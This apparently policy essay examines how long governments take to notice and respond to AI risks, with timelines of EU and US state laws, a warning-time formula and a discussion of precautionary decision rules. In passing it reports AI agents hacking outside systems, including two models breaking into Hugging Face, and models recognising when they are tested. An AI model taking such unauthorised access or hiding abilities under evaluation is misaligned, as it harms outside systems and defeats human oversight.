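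Other governments have had the same problem. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October, most of them from May or June. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that two OpenAI models had broken into the Hugging Face platform.

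Delays can begin inside the company developing the AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Sometimes the developer gets no clear warning. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability could go undetected until after release.

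Reporting deadlines can shorten this stage. California gives the largest developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and from January 2027 New York will give them 72 hours. These deadlines might not have helped Australia. They start only when the company learns of the incident, the rules may not cover a breach with minor effects, and the reports go to officials in California or New York, who would have to pass them on.

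### From proposal to obligation

The table below times the other four stages. It leaves out noticing, because no government noticed the general risks of AI on a particular day. A dash marks a stage that a measure skipped or that has no clear public date.

| Measure | Agreeing | Enacting | Taking effect | Enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 32 months, to December 2023 | 7 months, to July 2024 | 13 months, to August 2025 | 12 months, to August 2026 |
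| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | As above | As above | 41 months, to December 2027 | – |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI inside regulated products | As above | As above | 49 months, to August 2028 | – |
| EU amendment of the AI Act | 6 months, to May 2026 | Under 3 months, to July 2026 | 3 days | – |
| California, from the first bill (SB 1047) to SB 53 | 19 months, to September 2025 | About 2 weeks | 3 months, to January 2026 | Fines possible since January 2026 |
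| New York, RAISE Act | 3 months, to June 2025 | 6 months, to December 2025 | 12 months, to January 2027 | Fines possible from January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | – | July 2026 | About 5 months, to January 2027 (audits from 2028) | – |
| US order on frontier models | – | 2 June 2026 | About 2 months, to August 2026 | None, voluntary |
| White House Accord | – | 29 September 2026 | At once | None, voluntary |

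For most EU rules, the slowest stage is taking effect. The AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, and companies can follow official technical standards to show that they comply. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies to write these standards. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The bodies published the first standard in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

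The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because of the missing standards. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the rules for stand-alone systems by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI inside regulated products by a year. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026), the Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025, negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and the final vote came on 29 June. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original rules for stand-alone systems would have applied. The amendment took eight months from proposal to entry into force, compared with 39 months for the Act itself.

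The same amendment shows that the EU can also add restrictions quickly. During the negotiations, Parliament added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the Commission's original text did not contain it. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, less than 13 months after the Commission proposed the amendment. A ban on one clearly harmful use needs no technical standards, and few companies have to rebuild anything to comply.

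Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, have had legal duties in the EU since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, about three weeks after gaining these powers, according to Mätzler (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October, Euronews described safety incidents at the AI companies as the first test of enforcement (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about such incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU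 AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The AI Office can start quickly, but it may not be able to do much at once, because its evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026). National governments are further behind. The EU AI Act required each of the 27 member states to name a contact point for supervision by August 2025, and eight had reported doing so by March 2026.

In California, disagreement caused the delay. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest models, in February 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of experts for advice. Wiener then wrote the narrower SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 could take effect just three months later partly because it mainly requires large developers to publish and follow safety plans, which many already had. Bengio and colleagues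 count 12 companies that published or updated such plans in 2025.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act about three months after its introduction. Governor Kathy Hochul took another six months to sign it, and the state amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect in January 2027, as does Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Illinois will be the first state to require independent annual audits of frontier developers, but only from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). A model released on the day Pritzker signed the law could be a year and a half old before an auditor had to examine its developer's practices.

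The table makes institutions look faster than they are, because it includes only measures that passed. SB 1047 appears only because a successor became law. Many bills die with no successor, and a government that fails to act has no response time to record. On the other hand, these lawmakers were acting without a catastrophe, and a serious attack could make them agree much sooner.

### Washington in 2026

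President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 shows how quickly a government can act when it doesn't need a new law. Trump signed the order eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking ability defenders had so little warning of. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May, after inviting AI executives to the signing.

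The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 30 days to strengthen the cyber defence of government systems and set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. They had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers can show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing. According to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft would have allowed up to 90 days of early access, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14.

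The agencies finished roughly on time. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reports that an official said in August the framework was final. But the White House still had not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check how good it was.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document. It followed a run of incidents in which AI agents had hacked outside systems. Basu reports that it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Trump called it "morally binding". Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence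 Accord*, points out that it creates no legally binding rules. (On the same day, Trump ordered the federal government to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage.)

The Accord took so little time because it set no deadline and named no authority that could punish a company for ignoring it. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". A voluntary promise can still be useful if companies would keep it without enforcement, or if they fear a stricter law. But the Accord's response time of one day is not comparable with California's 23 months, because California can fine a developer that breaks its rules.

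### Fast advice and slow replacement

The cryptography disclosures of late 2026 show that a response can start long before it ends. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to withstand quantum computers. An unreleased Claude model had found the results, and one paper described a new attack. Three days later, the US standards agency NIST announced that it had assessed the work and remained confident in its standards (*NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security*).

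In a separate case, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet today while testing unreleased models. They told the US government before the public. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer, quantum-resistant methods. The companies made the finding public on 5 December in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They named no algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026).

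In this case, governments noticed early because the companies chose to tell them, and they agreed on advice within days. Following that advice will take much longer. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027. Both companies know more about the weaknesses than anyone else and have plenty of engineers, so most other organisations will probably need more time. The timetable that Britain's cybersecurity agency published in March 2025 gives organisations until 2028 to find out what they have to replace, until 2031 to replace the most important parts, and until 2035 to finish.

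The agency wrote that timetable with future quantum computers in mind, and organisations may now speed up. But they still have to find every device and program that uses the old methods, wait for suppliers to update them, and then test the replacements. Secrecy about the algorithms protects everyone in the meantime, but it also prevents organisations from knowing which systems to replace first.

In December 2026, officials could give useful advice within days only because quantum-resistant methods already existed. NIST began its search for them in 2016, when the danger was still theoretical, and published the first standards in August 2024, nearly eight years later. Without that work, the NSA would have had no replacement to recommend to the networks.

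### Rules that age while lawmakers make them

A law that is slow to pass can also be out of date by the time it takes effect. The clearest example is laws that use training computation to decide which models they cover. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and so needs stricter safety measures, if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10²⁶. Computation was a sensible proxy for capability when lawmakers chose these numbers, because companies can estimate it before training and the most capable models had generally used the most.

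EU negotiators agreed on their threshold in December 2023. When OpenAI introduced the first reasoning model in September 2024, the law was two months old, and its duties for such models took effect 11 months later. Bengio and colleagues write that gains increasingly come from techniques that developers use after initial training, including more computation when the model runs.

The threshold counts the operations used to train a model but not those it uses to answer questions. A language model needs about two operations per parameter to produce each token. With 100 billion parameters, that is 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so a 500-token answer takes about 10¹⁴. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about 10¹⁶, a hundred times as many. The longer reasoning may produce a much better answer, but it doesn't change the training total or, therefore, the model's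 legal status.

California's definition does count the computation used for reinforcement learning and other later training, which is how developers teach models to reason. The AI Act lets the Commission place a model in the stricter category even if it falls below the threshold, and change the threshold without new legislation, but these powers help only if the Commission uses them in time.

The EU took 32 months to get from its agreement in December 2023 to enforcement in August 2026. The Centre for Future Generations cites Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, while the computation used in large training runs grows four- to fivefold. At those rates, a developer in 2026 could match a 10²⁵-operation model from 2023 with about a nineteenth of the computation, well below the threshold. The largest training runs would have grown 40- to 70-fold,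 so a threshold that once covered only the most advanced models would also cover many ordinary ones.

The US executive order avoids this problem by using a test of capability. Under the order, the NSA uses classified tests of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". This rule does not go out of date when developers find a cheaper way to train, but it depends on good tests, and outsiders can't examine these because they are classified.

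### Whether institutions can keep up

Lawmakers as well as critics now claim that institutions cannot keep pace with AI. In September 2026, the sponsors of the New York, Illinois and California laws wrote in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) that AI advances were "likely to exceed the current speed of government action". They therefore asked the companies to agree among themselves on limits to the pace of development. The timelines support this claim for detailed, binding rules, but governments have issued orders, official advice and bans on a single use in anything from days to about a year.

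Some people reply that slowness is useful because it gives lawmakers time to find mistakes and makes it harder for a government to abuse its power. The AI Act is some evidence for this. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, and lawmakers added one after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, during the negotiations. If the EU had passed the law in a year, it would have missed the technology that now matters most. The Centre for Future Generations complains about slowness, but it also worries that the EU's efforts are premature and could lock institutions into the wrong approach.

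But time alone does not correct a law. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment mostly gave Brussels more time without fixing this. Nor did anyone update the computation threshold during months of legal review. This defence also applies only to agreeing and enacting laws. It does not justify governments hearing of a breach three months late or an enforcement office being left short of staff.

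Another reply is that existing law already covers much of the harm. An attacker who uses AI to break into a hospital commits the same crime as one who doesn't, so a prosecutor can bring charges without waiting for legislators to agree on and enact an AI statute. Trump's order takes this approach by directing the attorney general to prioritize existing laws on computer crime, identity fraud and wire fraud.

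Criminal law mostly applies after the harm is done, and it usually requires that someone intended the act. That suits cases against attackers, but it fits poorly when a company's AI agent breaks into a portal that nobody told it to enter. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives a different reason why current law is insufficient. People often can't find out why an AI system made a decision, so a rejected job applicant may be unable to tell whether the system treated them unfairly, and would then lack the evidence to use existing discrimination law.

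Emergency and executive powers are faster still. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next one. The government lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). The paper cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes.

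The episode disproves the strongest version of the claim, since a government did stop the use of frontier models very quickly. The method's weakness is that officials who can impose a restriction without giving public reasons can also drop it without giving any, and companies can't easily plan around it. Such powers are most useful for gaining time, and they would not work on an open-weight model after its release.

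The most serious objection is that institutions could move faster if politicians wanted them to. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, notes that the US government's AI testing centre has a budget of about $10 million a year, while the Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion overseeing drugs. The comparison exaggerates the neglect, because the drug agency supervises thousands of products and only a handful of companies build frontier models. But Congress could increase the centre's budget tenfold for less than $100 million a year. The veto of SB 1047 also supports Kornbluh's view, since California's legislature passed the bill in about seven months and one person, the governor, stopped it.

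Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that governments build up "regulatory debt" when they rely on laws written for other purposes instead of passing ones that suit new technologies. The United States never properly regulated the markets for personal data, cloud computing and online search on which AI companies now depend, so AI rules have little to build on. They contrast this with finance, where the body that oversees American stockbrokers works because nearly a century of securities law supports it and a federal agency supervises it.

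A lack of political will explains delays in Washington better than delays in Brussels. The EU had a law, a deadline and a majority in favour, but its standards bodies still missed two dates. Writing technical standards takes experts and consensus, which political enthusiasm doesn't supply. Regulatory debt also takes a long time to clear, so it has the same effect as slow procedure when a danger is months away.

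The cause of a delay matters when estimating the next one. Delays from political disagreement are unpredictable and could shrink to weeks after a shock. Delays from missing standards, untrained inspectors and old equipment will shrink much less, because fixing these problems takes time even after everyone agrees to do it.

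## Working out whether a response can arrive in time

A short formula can show whether a government has enough warning of a danger. Let *k* be the number of times capability must double before it reaches a dangerous level, *d* the time each doubling has taken so far, and *a* the factor by which progress has since sped up. Let *D* be any further delay before the harm because firms or the public must first adopt the technology. Then

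warning time = *kd*/*a* + *D*

and a response is in time if the response time, *R*, is no longer than that. Both clocks start at the first usable sign of the danger, so *R* includes any months in which nobody noticed it.

Security experts have long made comparisons of this kind. Mosca (2015) argued in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* that organisations must replace vulnerable encryption before anyone builds a large quantum computer, and even sooner if their data has to stay secret for a long time, because an eavesdropper can store encrypted messages now and read them once the computer exists. For a secret that must last ten years, *D* is in effect minus ten years.

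### Four doublings and a 30-month response

These inputs are illustrative and don't describe any real danger. Suppose the best models are four doublings short of a dangerous level (*k* = 4), each doubling has taken six months (*d* = 6), and the harm needs no adoption (*D* = 0). Suppose also that the response takes 30 months, which is seven months longer than California needed for its law and less than half the time the EU took to make its rules for general-purpose models enforceable.

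| Speed-up (*a*) | Danger arrives after | Response is late by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no acceleration) | 24 months | 6 months |
| 1.3 | 18.5 months | 11.5 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 18 months |
| 3 | 8 months | 22 months |

The values 1.3 and 3 are the ends of the range that METR considers plausible for Anthropic. In this example, the response is late even without acceleration, and doubling the pace of progress triples the delay. The response would arrive in time only if progress slowed by at least a fifth (*a* = 0.8).

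The first increases in speed reduce warning time the most. Doubling the speed of progress removes 12 months of warning, while tripling it removes only four more. Whether the true speed-up is 1.3 or 2 therefore matters more to a legislature than whether it is 2 or 3.

Trying several values, including some below 1, makes sense because forecasters have recently misjudged the pace. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone has sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4 percent in even their most aggressive model.

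### How weak the evidence is at the starting point

The same numbers show how early a government would have to begin. While it spends *R* months preparing a measure, capability doubles *aR*/*d* times. If the measure is to be ready just as capability reaches the dangerous level, work on it must start when capability is at a fraction

2^(−*aR*/*d*)

of that level. With no acceleration, five doublings fit into 30 months, so work must start at 1/32 of the dangerous level. At twice the speed, ten doublings fit, and work must start at 1/1024. At speed-ups of 1.3 and 3, the fractions are about 1/91 and 1/32,768.

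Doubling the speed of progress squares the fraction, because twice as many halvings separate the starting point from the danger. A government facing this faster progress has to act when the models are 32 times weaker than at the starting point for steady progress.

METR's time horizons illustrate this. Suppose the danger is a model that can do tasks that take a skilled person a month, or 160 working hours. At 1/32 of that level, models can do five-hour tasks, and an official could plausibly be worried. At 1/1024, they can do tasks of about nine minutes, roughly where METR's original tests put GPT-4 in November 2023. Few legislators would have voted for strict controls on month-long autonomous work because of that model.

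The evidence also stays weak for most of the wait. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* quotes a British entrepreneur who described exponential growth as "Nothing, nothing, nothing, everything." At twice the speed, capability is only at 3 percent of the dangerous level halfway through the 30 months, and at a quarter of it with six months left.

These fractions are right only if the government knows the pace in advance. If it plans for steady progress, starts at exactly 1/32 and then finds that progress has doubled in speed, the remaining five doublings take 15 months. The measure arrives 15 months late, even though the government started on time according to the best trend it had.

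### If the acceleration continues

So far *a* has been a fixed number, but if AI keeps speeding up AI research, the doubling time could continue to shrink. Suppose the first doubling still takes six months, but each later one takes 80 percent as long as the one before. The four doublings then take 6, 4.8, 3.84 and 3.07 months, for a total of 17.7 months instead of 24, and the response arrives about 12 months late.

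That is only slightly worse than a constant speed-up of 1.3. The difference grows when the danger is further away. If the danger is 12 doublings away, steady progress would take six years to reach it, leaving three and a half years to spare after a 30-month response. If progress were twice as fast throughout, there would be six months to spare. If each doubling took less time than the last, the danger would arrive in 28 months, two months before the response was ready.

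The 80 percent rule fits an endless series of doublings into 30 months, so this response would come too late for any danger, however many doublings away. This suggests that the rule can't hold for long. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines models in which capability reaches infinity at a finite date. Its author doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen, and notes that researchers usually expect such a model to stop matching reality before then. According to the paper, the limit may come from the time AI needs to complete one round of improving its successor. If no doubling could take less than two months, for example, the 12 doublings would take about 34 months, and the response would be in time. The result for four doublings would not change, because each of those already takes more than two months.

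Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used a similar rule in *Timelines Forecast*. They gave a 40 to 45 percent chance that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the last, even before counting any help from AI. One of their reasons was that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks. Under that rule, the four doublings take 20.6 months.

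Whether each doubling takes less time than the last depends on how much each round of research yields. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) use *r* for the number of times output doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates. Human population growth accelerated for most of history, with the population taking about 1,100 years to double from 200 million but only 40 to double from 3.2 billion. In a simple model where AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of software quality takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last. The 80 percent rule requires an *r* of about 1.5. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling would take 89 percent as long as the last. They think it about as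 likely as not that software improvements alone would keep progress accelerating.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help researchers more and more just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that Anthropic's researchers already work about ten times as fast as they would without AI, and thinks the acceleration could still compound very quickly. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious. Davidson thinks a twofold speed-up without a severe shortage of computing power for experiments rules out the most pessimistic views of that bottleneck, but that the shortage could still appear later. Planners therefore have reason to consider continued acceleration as one possible case, but not to treat it as the default.

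### Ten years of diffusion

Suppose the harm also needs ten years of adoption, so *D* is 120 months, and everything else stays the same. The warning time is then 144 months with no acceleration, 128 at three times the speed, and about 138 with shrinking doublings. The response takes 30 months, so it arrives in time in every case, with at least eight years to spare.

The response would be in time even if models reached the dangerous level today, because adoption would still take ten years. If *D* is longer than *R*, the response won't be late, however fast capabilities grow. The same legislature could therefore be 18 months late for a cyberattack, which needs almost no diffusion, and eight and a half years early for a change in office work.

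AI might shorten *D* by helping firms adopt it. At twice the speed, however, the response would be late only if adoption took less than 18 months instead of ten years. A government can also use up the margin by waiting. It can safely spend the eight and a half years gathering evidence, but if it hasn't begun to respond by the end of them, it is in the same position as with the cyberattack.

### Where the calculation misleads

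To use the formula, we need to set a dangerous level, and nobody agrees on one. Lifland and Jurkovic each estimated the time horizon a model would need to do any coding task as well as the best engineer at a leading AI company, only much faster and more cheaply. Lifland put it at ten years of human work and Jurkovic at a month and a half. These estimates differ by more than six doublings, or about 28 months at the 4.5-month doubling time they both used. That is almost the entire response time in the example.

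People can disagree about whether a company has crossed a threshold even when the threshold is written down. In its filing to go public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI-driven acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its assessment of Anthropic, thinks the company has already crossed it.

Small changes to a model can also move its forecast by years. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that fixing errors and weaknesses moved one version of Lifland's median forecast from August 2027 to November 2029. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) later moved the group's median for full coding automation by three to five years. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace a company's entire research staff would probably arrive in 2027. Shifts like these are as large as *R*, so a single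 warning time stated to the month gives very little information about a real danger.

Capability has no natural unit either, and this affects the starting fraction more than the warning time. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best models gain about 14 points a year, so a danger 28 points away is 24 months off, or 12 at twice the speed, just as in the example. But a response that takes 30 months has to start when the best models are 35 points below the danger at the normal pace, and 70 points below it at the doubled pace. On this scale, doubling the speed doubles the distance instead of squaring the starting fraction. Both descriptions rest on the same evidence, so "1/1024 of the dangerous level" is no more exact than "70 points below it". The shape of the trend is also uncertain. Epoch AI tried seven kinds of curve on its capability data, from a straight line to an exponential, and they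 can imply very different futures.

Real progress also comes in separate releases rather than smoothly. GPT-5.1 followed GPT-5 in less than 100 days, according to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), and a 30-month response would span at least nine such intervals. Most releases are small steps, but one about seven months ahead of its trend, as Claude Mythos Preview was, would cut the first warning time in the table from 24 months to 17.

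A crisis can shorten the response time. Suppose political argument takes up 12 of the 30 months, and a disaster cuts that to one. *R* falls to 19 months, which is soon enough at the steady pace, but about two weeks late at a speed-up of 1.3 and seven months late at a speed-up of 2. However, the disaster may be the harm the measure was meant to prevent. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* also warns that long delays can "force hurried action later".

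A late response also doesn't guarantee harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly compares the interval between important changes to AI systems with the time needed to respond to them. It cautions that an interval shorter than the response time doesn't prove that safeguards will fail, since existing restrictions may already cover a change, and a developer can postpone deployment until a response is ready. Postponing deployment helps little, however, if the danger arises inside the developer's organization or someone has already published the model's weights.

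Finally, the formula deals with one danger at a time, but several can arise at once. If a government has an 80 percent chance of responding in time to each of five independent dangers, it has a 33 percent chance of responding in time to all five. The responses may also compete for the same few experts. If one team needs 12 months for each of two dangers and can work on only one at a time, the second danger has a response time of 24 months.

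## Deciding whether to act before the evidence is complete

A government that needs 30 months to respond to a danger that may be 12 months away will be late if it waits for proof. Acting now could still be the wrong choice, because the danger may never appear and an early measure can itself do harm. Lawyers, philosophers and economists have proposed several rules for making this choice. They disagree mainly about what a government can learn while it waits and what it can undo later.

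### The weak and strong precautionary principles

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is in the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, governments should not use scientific doubt as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. This version is weak because a government can still decline to act if the threat is minor or every available measure costs too much.

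The *Wingspread Statement*, which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998 after a meeting in Wisconsin, goes much further. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if the threat is neither serious nor irreversible. It also places the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity.

Suppose tests suggest, but don't prove, that a new AI model could help people attack hospital networks. Under the Rio rule, a government could not use that uncertainty as a reason not to require another month of testing, if the testing is worth its cost. Under the Wingspread rule, the developer could not release the model until it had shown the model was safe. No developer can prove that a general-purpose model is harmless in every use, so a literal reading of the Wingspread rule would prevent the release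 of any such model.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the principle's most prominent critic, argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong version "leads in no direction at all", because every option creates some risk, including doing nothing. In the hospital example, releasing the model may help attackers, but withholding it may leave hospitals without a tool that finds flaws in their software. A rule that forbids any step that threatens harm would therefore forbid both.

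Sunstein thinks people find the precautionary principle helpful only because they overlook some of the risks. They mind a loss more than a missed gain, so they give more weight to people harmed by a new drug than to patients who died waiting for it. They also react to how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is.

Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replied that shifting the burden of proof gives firms a reason to research the risks of their own products. Drug regulation supports this reply. A drug company has to prove a limited set of claims about one product, and this requirement does not paralyse drug agencies, which approve new medicines every year. Sunstein's objection is therefore convincing against a principle that applies to all risks, but much weaker against a law that assigns the burden of proof for a named activity. The principle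 does not help lawmakers decide which activities deserve such a law.

### A narrower rule for catastrophes

Sunstein accepts special precautions against catastrophic or irreversible harm, as long as officials also weigh the precautions' downsides. In his later essay *‘We simply do not know’*, he considers cases where nobody can put a probability on the catastrophe.

The decision is easy when even the lowest estimate of a rule's benefits exceeds its cost. For example, a government should adopt a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million if its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion. This comparison cannot settle the decision when the lowest estimate is zero, as it is for a rule against a disaster that may never have been possible.

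For those harder cases, some philosophers recommend *maximin*, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Stephen Gardiner gives the example of two gambles, one that pays $100 or gets you shot and another that pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second is clearly better. Gardiner, who builds on John Rawls, limits the rule to situations in which the threat is credible, there are no reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and the people choosing care little about what they give up to avoid it.

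One of Sunstein's objections is that people usually care a great deal about what they give up. Eliminating the worst cases of AI would also eliminate "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". That is a good argument against a permanent ban on advanced AI, but Gardiner's conditions can still hold for a smaller measure. Delaying one model's release by two months leaves its users without a somewhat better tool for that time. If the model might plausibly help someone start a pandemic, most people would accept the delay without knowing the odds.

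The requirement that the threat be credible matters most in practice and is easy to apply too loosely. Gardiner thought genetically modified crops were a good case for maximin, and the philosopher Jon Elster made a similar argument about nuclear power. Sunstein observes that both examples now look badly out of date.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Even when people can estimate the probabilities, there may be a reason to wait. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that a decision-maker who cannot undo a choice and expects to know more later should count the value of keeping the choice open. Economists call this *option value*, and it applies even to someone who cares only about the average result.

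Suppose a developer wants to publish an open-weight model. If the model is safe, it will be worth $10 million a year to its users for ten years. There is a 20 percent chance that it is dangerous, in which case publishing it will cause a net loss of $300 million. A year of testing would show whether the model is safe.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 | $20 million |
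| Test for a year, then publish only if safe | 0.8 × 90 | $72 million |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then publish | 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 300 | $12 million |

Publishing now has a positive expected value, so it would pass a simple comparison of costs and benefits, but testing first is worth $52 million more. A test that never raised a false alarm would be worth waiting for even if it caught only one dangerous model in seven.

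The advantage of testing first disappears if the developer can undo the release. Suppose the developer runs the model on its own servers and can withdraw it after a year, by which time a dangerous model would have done $30 million of damage. Releasing it at once is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 30, or $74 million, slightly more than testing first. Open-weight releases can't be withdrawn in this way, which is the main reason to treat them more cautiously than hosted ones.

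Fast progress makes each month of waiting more expensive. Suppose better models will replace this one after two years instead of ten, and it is worth $50 million in each of those two years. A year of testing then uses up half its useful life. Testing is worth $40 million, still more than publishing at once, but the margin has shrunk from $52 million to $20 million. A three-month test would be worth $70 million, so a government that expects fast progress has good reason to pay for faster tests.

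Restrictions can also be hard to undo. A law may outlast the danger it was meant to address, and a company that loses its customers during a delay may never win them back. Option value therefore favours whichever choice is easier to reverse, which is sometimes to let a technology go ahead.

### A model in which faster growth calls for slower adoption

Economists have applied this reasoning to AI and reached opposite conclusions. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) imagine an economy in which each of many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, such as mass disinformation or AI-aided cyberattacks. If it does, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. For example, schools might be unable to remove chatbots even after learning that they harm students.

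The main result follows from two assumptions. The first is that damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, because a more capable system does more harm when people misuse it. The second is that society learns about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology, so each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely.

A sector should then switch when

this year's gain > chance of disaster this year × chance of being stuck × value of all later losses

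Waiting another year to adopt a new technology gives up only one year's gain, but a sector that gets stuck with it suffers losses in every later year. Faster growth makes those losses much larger. At the 4 percent annual discount rate in Acemoglu and Lensman's example, a loss that starts at $1 a year and grows by 2.6 percent annually is worth about $71 today. If it grows by 3.8 percent, it is worth $500. So the best policy can be to adopt the technology more slowly when it improves faster, even though faster improvement makes it more attractive.

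The paper's example assumes a 20 percent chance that a disaster is possible and, if it is, an average wait of 20 years before it happens. Half of the sectors using the technology would then be unable to stop using it, and would suffer damage worth one to five times their output. The best path reaches full adoption after about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one. Part of this delay arises because the example assumes that the new technology starts out no more productive than the old one, so adopting it early brings little gain.

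People who cite this result to support a slowdown should also mention its limits. If the damage in a sector would be smaller than the technology's output there, faster growth calls for faster adoption. Even if the damage would be large, faster growth can justify more adoption in the early years. The calculation also breaks down if growth reaches the discount rate, because the total value of future output is then infinite. Indefinite growth of 15 percent a year, the rate in Anthropic's extreme scenario for 2030, would be far outside the range the model can handle.

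In this model, private firms would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. A social media company could profit from AI that spreads disinformation, so one of the most harmful uses might come first. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use according to the harm in each sector. If that is impractical, they would keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen and leave its use elsewhere unrestricted.

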